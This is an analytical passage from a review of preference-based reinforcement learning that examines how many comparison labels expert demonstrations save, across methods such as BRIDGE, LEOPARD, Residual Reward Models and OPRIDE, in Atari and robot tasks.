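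| Term | 10 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the reward | 24.7 | 6.0 | About fourfold |
| Learning the environment | 44.7 | 4.5 | Tenfold |

A hundredfold increase in demonstrations thus reduces the first term only about fourfold. The complete theorem in the paper's appendix is less favourable. Its logarithm also contains a part that grows with $T/\sqrt{n\gamma}$, which falls much more slowly than $T/n$ as $n$ grows. With the same values and all other constants at 1, the hundredfold increase reduces the first term by only about 20%. The appendix also has an additional term that falls with the fourth root of $n$, or about threefold in this example. The simpler form with $T/n$ applies when the agent already knows how the environment works.

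In both versions, regret approaches zero, or at least stops depending on exploration, as the number of demonstrations grows. This supports the general claim that demonstrations make learning from comparisons easier. But an agent that may only run policies close to an excellent expert's has little regret even if it ignores every answer. The bound therefore limits how badly the agent performs while people are labelling, without showing how many labels they can leave out.

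### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof assumes that the demonstrations come from the best policy, judged by the same preferences that later decide the comparisons. Like DemPref, BRIDGE assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. The proof also requires a finite number of states and actions, and $\gamma$ greater than zero.

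The first assumption matters most for the label saving. If the demonstrator is weak, like the expert in Enduro, a tight boundary around the expert's play would exclude better policies that the agent could have learned from labels. More demonstrations would exclude even more of these policies, because they tighten the boundary around the wrong policy.

Macuglia and colleagues tested imperfect demonstrations in the gridworld by replacing some of the expert's actions with random ones. The table shows the share of candidate policies that stayed inside the boundary, averaged over 100 runs.

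| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random actions | 20% random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 20 | 92% | 96% | 99% |
| 40 | 59% | 80% | 95% |
| 80 | 29% | 66% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 66% | 95% |

With clean demonstrations, the first 10 excluded almost none of the candidate policies, but 80 excluded most of them. When one action in ten was random, about two thirds of the candidates remained after 80 demonstrations, and 1,000 did no better. When one in five was random, demonstrations hardly narrowed the search, however many there were. A wide boundary around the remaining candidates probably still contains the best policy, but nearly all of the narrowing must then come from comparisons.

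The test also used random errors, which are a mild kind of noise because they have no consistent direction. A person who has misunderstood the task makes the same mistake in every demonstration, which could leave BRIDGE with a small set of candidates that are all wrong.

### Lower regret in four environments

In its main experiments, BRIDGE had lower total regret than both behavioural cloning and a method that learns from comparisons alone. This was true in two environments with only a few states, including the gridworld, and in two simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, and in Ant, a four-legged robot has to run. The number of demonstrations ranged from 2 to 30, and a program answered all the comparisons using the true reward.

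The gridworld result is hard to reconcile with the table on noise. In the gridworld run, the boundary left fewer than 50 of 500,000 policies after 10 demonstrations, whereas the same number of demonstrations left 99.9% of the candidates in the table. The researchers must have set the radius or chosen the candidates differently. How much a given number of demonstrations narrows the search therefore depends largely on tuning.

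In tests on Reacher, BRIDGE with a large radius did about as badly as the method without a boundary. Reducing the radius helped up to a point, but when it was too small, the boundary excluded the best policies and no number of comparisons could bring them back. In a real task, nobody would know the true reward, so it would be hard to tell when the radius had become too small.

For the two robot tasks, the researchers had to simplify the method because there are infinitely many possible policies:

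- They built a pool of candidates by adding small or large random changes to the cloned policy.
- They measured distance by the difference in average features instead of the Hellinger distance.
- They assumed that the system already knows how the environment responds to actions.
- They compared the policy that currently looks best with a random one, instead of searching for the most informative pair.
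- They collected 10 answers on each pair of policies, so 200 rounds used 2,000 labels.

These choices are reasonable, but the theorem does not cover the resulting method. They also blur the comparison with learning from labels alone, because the baseline meant to use no demonstrations searched the same pool, which the researchers had built around the cloned policy. In the gridworld, its candidates also included the policies that had passed the demonstration filter. The baseline therefore already benefited somewhat from demonstrations, and one that truly used none would probably have done worse. The experiments show that a boundary helps an agent choose among ready-made candidates, but they cannot show how many labels the demonstrations saved in total.

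### Why the rates do not carry over to Atari

DemPref needs so few comparisons because the features are known. It only has to learn their weights, three for Fetch and four each for Driver and Lunar Lander, and it can estimate these from a few dozen answers. The reward model in the Atari system has to learn to recognise objects such as keys and enemies from the screen before it can learn what they are worth. A demonstration that replaces 20 comparisons in Driver removes two thirds of the labelling there, whereas 20 labels are 0.3% of the full schedule for an Atari game.

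DemPref also leaves out exploration, the main benefit of demonstrations in the hardest Atari games. Its trajectories come from a planning program that can produce any behaviour the robot is capable of, so the demonstrations only provide information about the reward. It also measures success by how close the learned weights are to the true ones, but close weights can still produce a poor policy, and a good policy can come from weights that are far off.

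BRIDGE's result is no easier to transfer to Atari. Its radius grows with the number of states, and an Atari game has far more states than a 16-square grid. The expert in the Atari study was not optimal in any game, and some important states, such as the later rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, appear in very few recordings. Even if all the assumptions held, any exchange rate calculated from the bound would depend on its unknown constants.

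The Atari results alone vary too much to give a single rate. In Q\*bert, recordings of about five games let the agent beat the full-schedule baseline with at least 5,667 fewer labels. That is a saving of more than 1,100 labels per recorded game, over 40 times the highest rate measured for DemPref. In Enduro, the recordings saved no labels and lowered the agent's score.

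## Do demonstrations still save labels when comparisons are used better?

Ibarz and colleagues measured the benefit of demonstrations against a baseline agent that started by acting at random and learned from randomly chosen pairs of clips. Demonstrations save fewer labels when the baseline is stronger, as earlier results with the A3C agent in BeamRider had shown. Since then, researchers have found ways to choose better pairs, explore before the first label arrives and start from a rough reward. They have also found ways to learn more from each demonstration, which could increase the saving again.

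In most of the newer tests, demonstrations still improve performance with the same number of labels. But some methods that use no demonstrations now need so few labels that recording an expert could take longer than the labelling it would replace.

### Training on demonstrations and comparisons together

LEOPARD, which Brown and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper on mixed demonstrations, turns all feedback into rankings and trains the reward model on them throughout the run. A comparison ranks one clip above another. A demonstration ranks above every trajectory the agent has produced so far, and above any demonstration the person considers worse. LEOPARD can also learn from recordings of failed attempts, which rank below the agent's behaviour.

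For a demonstration $D$, the reward model predicts the probability that a person would pick it from a set containing $D$ and every trajectory $\tau_k$ ranked below it:

$$P(D) = \frac{e^{R(D)}}{e^{R(D)} + \sum_k e^{R(\tau_k)}}.$$

With only one lower-ranked trajectory, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the predicted reward is 2 for the demonstration and 1, 1 and 0 for three agent trajectories. The probability is then 7.4 / (7.4 + 6.4), or 53%, and the loss is 0.63. If training raises the demonstration's reward to 4, the probability rises to 89% and the loss falls to 0.11. As the agent improves, its new trajectories join the set, and the reward model has to learn the remaining differences between them and the expert's.

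Brown and colleagues prove that if the total loss is below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, the learned reward agrees with every ranking. The total is a sum of positive terms, and each pair in the wrong order contributes at least $\ln(1 + e^0) = \ln 2$, so a smaller total means that no pair is in the wrong order.

This guarantee matters when the agent has to pass through mediocre behaviour to reach good behaviour. Suppose the agent currently does A, B is better, C is best, and the agent can only discover C through B. The person demonstrates both B and C. A simpler method that only requires the demonstrations as a group to beat the agent could give C a high reward but B a lower reward than A. The agent would then lose reward whenever it tried B, and it would never find C. LEOPARD avoids this by requiring each demonstration to rank above A.

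However, the same rule does harm when the demonstrator is weak. The Atari expert usually lost at Pong, while agents learned to win by 19 points. LEOPARD would keep ranking the expert's losses above the agent's wins, even when the comparisons favoured the wins. The Atari system limits this harm by making automatic labels only at the start of training. Brown and colleagues' experiments do not test this weakness, because their demonstrations come from the best of several agents trained on the true reward.

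LEOPARD also uses demonstrations only to train the reward model. The agent starts from random behaviour and never imitates the expert directly, so it lacks the step-by-step guidance that the margin loss gave the Atari agent in Montezuma's Revenge.

### How LEOPARD compares with older combinations

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD in four simulated environments. The agent runs on two legs in Half Cheetah and on four in Ant. In Lunar Lander it must land a spacecraft safely, and in Cliff Walking it must cross a small grid without stepping off a cliff. The team ran each condition with 16 random seeds, compared with three runs per condition in the Atari study. A program gave all the feedback, and its answers to comparisons included random errors, mostly on close pairs.

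Brown and colleagues compared LEOPARD with two other ways of combining the same demonstrations and comparisons. Adversarial imitation with preferences trains on both at once, using a network that learns to tell the agent from the expert. The more common approach learns a reward from the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning and then fine-tunes it on comparisons. They tried several training lengths for each alternative, and the table shows the best average score in each environment.

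| Environment | LEOPARD | Adversarial imitation with preferences | Demonstrations, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 25 | 1,540 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | −172 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −684 | −1,720 |
| Ant | 2,630 | 150 | −766 |

LEOPARD won by a wide margin in every test. The Cliff Walking scores overstate how well the common approach did, because they leave out runs with extremely low scores, which made up 7 of the 16 runs at its best setting.

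Surprisingly, though, replacing half of the demonstrations with comparisons lowered the common approach's score in all four environments. With twice as many demonstrations and no comparisons, the same inverse reinforcement learning method scored 1,790 in Half Cheetah, 849 in Cliff Walking, −159 in Lunar Lander and 1,780 in Ant. Its Cliff Walking score also beat LEOPARD's.

An experiment in *Residual Reward Models* suggests why. The researchers trained a reward model on 50 demonstrations of a simulated arm pressing a button, then switched to comparisons after 400,000 steps. The switch changed the loss function, and the training updates shrank almost to zero. The reward model stopped learning, and the agent's success rate never rose above about 20%.

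The Atari system trains on demonstrations and comparisons together to some extent, although Brown and colleagues cite the study as an example of training on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. Its reward model uses the same loss for automatic and ordinary labels, and the agent keeps the demonstrations in its memory for the whole run. LEOPARD beat a weaker method that uses demonstrations and comparisons in sequence, but that does not show it would beat the 2018 Atari system.

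### Half the comparisons and half the demonstrations

Brown and colleagues also trained LEOPARD on each kind of feedback alone and on half the amount of each:

| Environment | All the comparisons | All the demonstrations | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 4,960 | 5,020 | 5,650 |
| Cliff Walking | −252 | 580 | 670 |
| Lunar Lander | −163 | −34 | −140 |
| Ant | 1,510 | 3,000 | 2,630 |

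They tried two further mixtures that included failed demonstrations. Among all five options, half of each won only in Half Cheetah, and demonstrations alone won in Lunar Lander and Ant. In Cliff Walking, successful and failed demonstrations together scored highest, at 883. (The paper's text instead names the mixture of all three kinds of feedback, which scored 514 according to its table.)

These results are weak evidence about which mixture is best. In Half Cheetah, an even mix of demonstrations and comparisons beat demonstrations alone by 630 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 680. The differences in Cliff Walking and Ant are also smaller than their standard errors, and only the one in Lunar Lander approaches two standard errors.

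In all four environments, the agent with half the comparisons and some demonstrations scored at least as well on average as the agent with all the comparisons. Demonstrations therefore saved about half or more of the labels needed to reach the same score. In Cliff Walking, the saving has no clear ratio, because the agent with comparisons alone hardly learned anything. Its average score was almost exactly −250, which is what an agent gets if it loses one point on each of 250 steps and never reaches the goal or falls.

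The saving is more consistent here than in the Atari games, probably in part because the demonstrators were near-perfect. But Brown and colleagues tuned the two budgets to LEOPARD's performance instead of matching them on human time. The mixture saves time only if all the demonstrations would take less time than all the comparisons.

For some of these tasks, human demonstrations almost certainly would not save labels. A person can judge at a glance whether a simulated ant is running well, but could hardly demonstrate running by controlling all eight of its joints at once. The demonstrations used here came from a program that could do this without difficulty.

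Language models usually learn from demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, an order that fits Raghavendra and colleagues' results on how to split a budget. Lu and colleagues' *URPO* comes closer to joint training and succeeds in merging the agent with the reward model, but it leaves open whether human-written answers should stay in the training data while the model learns from comparisons. Brown and colleagues suggest that LEOPARD could train language models on both at once, but they have not tested this.

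### A rough reward instead of an expert

Demonstrations give an agent some idea of the task before the first comparison. *Residual Reward Models* tests whether that idea could come from somewhere else. The method adds a learned correction to a fixed starting reward $r^0$:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r^0(s,a)).$$

Comparisons train only the correction $r'$. For instance, $r^0$ may give −0.2 for hovering next to a button and −0.3 for pressing it from a slightly awkward position. If annotators prefer the press, $r'$ can learn to add 0.5 to it, raising its total to 0.2, above hovering.

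The researchers obtained the starting reward in three ways:

- **From demonstrations:** an inverse reinforcement learning method fitted a reward to 50 recordings of the task.
- **By hand:** for the robot arm, a short formula penalised the distance from the hand to the object and from the object to its goal.
- **From a language model:** GPT-5 read the source code of the environment and wrote a reward function. The researchers requested five candidates for each task and kept the one that ran best.

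They added each starting reward to PEBBLE, a 2021 method that *SURF* also built on. PEBBLE explores without any reward before the first comparisons and, like the Atari system, updates the rewards of old experience whenever the reward model changes. They tested the combinations on four tasks with a simulated robot arm and two with walking robots, using a scripted teacher and ten runs each.

All three starting rewards beat plain PEBBLE with the same number of labels, so demonstrations still helped a fairly modern method. On the arm tasks, however, demonstrations helped the least of the three. GPT-5's reward led to the highest success rate and the fastest learning, and the hand-written formula also did well. The researchers attribute the weaker result to the limited range of situations in the demonstrations, which gives the agent little guidance outside those situations.

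The difference grew when labels became scarce. The usual schedule for the arm tasks provides 50 labels every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 labels over half a million steps. With only 5 labels at a time, or 500 in total, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%. When the hand-written or GPT-5 reward was added, which took only a few lines of code, the success rate stayed at 85% or more. The agent with the demonstration-based reward struggled, even though it had 50 recordings of a nearly perfect performance.

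Contractors in the Atari study mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, so a test with wrong labels is relevant. The table shows success rates from such a test on the button-pressing task. The agents in this test use MRN, another method for learning from comparisons, instead of PEBBLE.

| Starting reward | 10% of labels wrong | 15% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| From demonstrations | 47% | 29% |
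| Hand-written | 99% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 49% |

When one label in ten was wrong, demonstrations nearly tripled the success rate. The Atari experiments left open whether demonstrations can make up for poor labels, and this result supports the idea that they can. But the starting rewards, which took less human effort, again raised the success rate more.

These results depend on having a convenient description of the task. The hand-written formula uses the exact positions of the hand and the object, which an agent that sees only a game screen does not have. When the simulated arm had to learn from camera images, the demonstration-based reward did best. Part of its advantage came from an image-processing network already trained on the demonstrations. When the other agents were given the same network, they caught up or did better.

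GPT-5's rewards also had flaws. In a walking task, its reward function gave a robot half the maximum reward for standing still at the right height, so the correction first had to cancel that incentive. The agent learned more slowly than it did with a simple hand-written reward for staying upright.

Even a badly wrong starting reward can be useful. When the researchers reversed the sign of the hand-written formula, the button-pressing agent still reached 100% success. The correction receives the starting reward as an input, so it can learn that low values are good. A system that treated demonstrations this way might learn when to distrust a poor expert, whereas LEOPARD always ranks the expert highest.

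In the only one of these experiments that used human labels, five volunteers gave 400 labels for a window-opening task, which would take about half an hour at the Atari labelling speed. The agent with a starting reward learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. However, the starting reward was a hand-written formula, so the test provides no evidence about demonstrations.

### Better questions and better exploration

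Agents can also save labels without any starting reward. *SENIOR* changes both which clips the annotator sees and where the agent goes. It looks for clips in which the robot's hand moves a lot, then pairs those in which the hand moves in clearly different directions. The annotator can easily tell such clips apart and no longer wastes labels on clips in which nothing happens.

For exploration, *SENIOR* gives the agent a bonus that depends on the ratio

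$$\frac{\text{how common a position is in the labelled clips}}{\text{how common it is in the agent's recent experience}}.$$

If the hand is near the lock in 10% of positions in the labelled clips but only 2% of the agent's recent positions, the ratio is 5, and the bonus encourages the agent to move back towards the lock. The bonus shrinks over time, so the learned reward eventually becomes the main influence on the agent's behaviour.

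On a door-locking task, *SENIOR* reached nearly 100% success with 250 scripted labels. The other methods needed 1,000 or more, so it saved at least three quarters of the labels without an expert. Its average success rate over six arm tasks was 97%, compared with 70% for the best other method. Its performance fell sharply when 10% of the labels were wrong.

*UBP2* explores by planning. It learns to predict how the environment responds to actions, simulates possible sequences of actions and chooses those that are predicted to earn a high reward or lead somewhere it is still uncertain about. It starts without demonstrations, earlier recordings or a pretrained model. Its success rate, averaged over all of training on ten arm tasks, was 76%. The rate was 69% for a version that ignored uncertainty only when choosing comparisons, and 63% for one that also ignored it when planning.

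These methods provide some of the benefit that demonstrations did in Atari, by taking the agent to places worth labelling. But their tasks are much easier to explore than Montezuma's Revenge. A robot arm at a table is never far from the object it has to move, while the game requires a long and precise sequence of actions before the first point. Even so, *UBP2* averaged only 30% on a hammering task, one of its hardest.

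### Expert behaviour hidden in old recordings

The smallest label counts come from methods that learn from a fixed collection of recordings. *OPRIDE* used ten labels per task for its simulated arm. It trains two estimates of how valuable each recorded clip is, counting the rewards that follow later, and shows the annotator the pair on which they disagree most:

$$\left| \left(V_1(\tau_1) - V_2(\tau_1)\right) - \left(V_1(\tau_2) - V_2(\tau_2)\right) \right|.$$

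Suppose the two estimates are 10 and 5 for clip A, 4 and 9 for clip B, and 8 and 3 for clip C. The estimates differ by 5 points on every clip. But when A is compared with C, A leads by 2 under both estimates, so the formula gives 0 and the annotator's answer would not help choose between the estimates. When A is compared with B, A leads by 6 under the first estimate and B leads by 4 under the second. The formula gives $|5 - (-5)| = 10$, the sum of those two leads, and the annotator's answer will show which estimate is wrong.

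Choosing pairs by disagreement about value instead of immediate reward keeps the questions relevant. The reward may be very uncertain in a dead end that no good policy would enter, so a label there would be wasted. On a sweeping task, the score was 79 when the researchers used disagreement about value and 18 when they used disagreement about reward.

However, the recordings contain expert behaviour. For each arm task, the researchers collected 1,000 trajectories. Fifty came from a hand-written program that performs the task, with some random noise added, and the other 950 came from the same program with a random action at 80% of the steps. The fifty are in effect unlabelled demonstrations, and the ten labels help the system learn what is good about them.

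A control experiment shows how much the recordings can contribute. The researchers trained agents on the same data with a reward of zero everywhere, which requires no labels:

| Task | Zero reward, no labels | *OPRIDE*, ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 58 | 59 |
| Push past a wall | 82 | 102 |
| Hammer | 38 | 50 |
| Sweep | 29 | 79 |
| Push a coffee cup | 8 | 59 |

In the first task, the labels added almost nothing. Algorithms that learn from fixed recordings tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour, so they can do well with a meaningless reward if the recordings are good. In the last two tasks, the labels accounted for most of the improvement. Learning these tasks took more human work than giving ten labels, because somebody also had to write a program that could already do them.

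### Fifteen people and five Atari games

*OPRIDE* also includes a test with human labels on Atari. Fifteen people with gaming experience each compared 50 pairs per game, which makes 750 labels per game if the system pooled them. That is an hour of work at the speed Ibarz and colleagues assumed. Four of the five games also appear in the 2018 study:

| Game | 2018, no demonstrations, 6,800 labels | 2018, demonstrations, 6,800 labels | *OPRIDE*, 750 human labels | Weakest rival in the *OPRIDE* test |
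|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 100 | 85 | 257 | 80 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 18 | 9 |
| Q\*bert | 5,800 | 14,000 | 13,535 | 6,844 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 500 | 3,478 | 2,460 |

In Q\*bert, *OPRIDE* almost matched the 2018 agent that used demonstrations, with about a ninth of the labels, and its labels came from people instead of a synthetic oracle. Taken at face value, this means that better use of comparisons has replaced demonstrations in Q\*bert, the only game where the labels saved by demonstrations could be expressed as a ratio.

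The researchers do not state who or what produced the recorded Atari play. If it came from agents trained on the real score, the recordings would contain skilled play that the 2018 agents had to discover for themselves. The Seaquest scores point in that direction, and the recordings of that game may well have included a player that surfaced for air. Even the weakest rival scored more than twice as much as any 2018 agent in the table, so the clever choice of questions cannot be the main reason for the higher scores.

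Comparing methods within the test is more reliable. *OPRIDE* scored 63% more than the next-best method in Q\*bert and 67% more in Breakout. This suggests that good questions still help when people answer them. The test did not include Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye or Hero, where demonstrations had helped most.

### Adding demonstrations to a label-efficient method

A direct test would run a modern method with and without demonstrations, then reduce the number of labels in the run with demonstrations until the scores matched. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) reports part of such a test. Its system, MoP-RL, learns to predict the environment and shows the annotator predicted trajectories, so it can collect labels without moving the robot.

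MoP-RL uses demonstrations to train a first version of its reward model. It clones the expert's behaviour, simulates the clone in a learned dynamics model with varying amounts of random action, and assumes that attempts with less randomness are better. It also ranks the demonstrations above all the simulated attempts. Like the automatic labels in Atari, these rankings take no annotator time.

Liu and colleagues tested this in a maze, with a program that skipped close pairs and answered all other comparisons correctly. They used two demonstrations when the agent was given its position and ten when it was given only images.

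| Version | Labels | Training episodes | Success without demonstrations | Success with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 60 | 18 | 0% | 100% |
| Position | 60 | 24 | 56% | 100% |
| Position | 60 | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Images | 1,000 | 800 | 25% | 69% |

Demonstrations clearly helped when both agents had the same number of labels. In the simple maze, both agents eventually solved the task with 60 labels, but the one with demonstrations needed fewer training episodes. In the image maze, the agent without demonstrations might have needed many more labels to reach 69%, or might never have reached it. Liu and colleagues did not vary the number of labels, so we can't calculate from their results how many labels demonstrations saved. Each percentage also comes from only 16 test attempts.

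*Residual Reward Models* did vary the labels, but it compared its demonstration-based agent with plain PEBBLE, which lacks the demonstrations and also has an initial phase of free exploration that the other agents skip. When the new method started with a reward of zero, it did worse than PEBBLE at first, so the comparison may understate what the demonstrations added.

Even if demonstrations still halve the number of labels, they save less time as methods improve and need fewer labels. If a method like *SENIOR* needs only 250 labels, halving them saves 10 minutes at the Atari labelling speed, which is less time than it took to record the shortest set of Atari demonstrations.

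Q\*bert is a more extreme case. The 2018 demonstrations took 84 minutes to record, while *OPRIDE*'s 750 labels would take an hour. For anyone who could obtain suitable recordings of ordinary play, making those demonstrations would therefore take longer than labelling, even if they replaced every label. Half of the demonstrations worked about as well in 2018. Recording that half would take 42 minutes, so it would have to replace more than 70% of the labels to save time.

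A short demonstration would still be worth recording if each comparison were slow. If a comparison took 45 seconds, as long as DemPref needed to generate one, cutting 250 labels to 125 would save more than an hour and a half.
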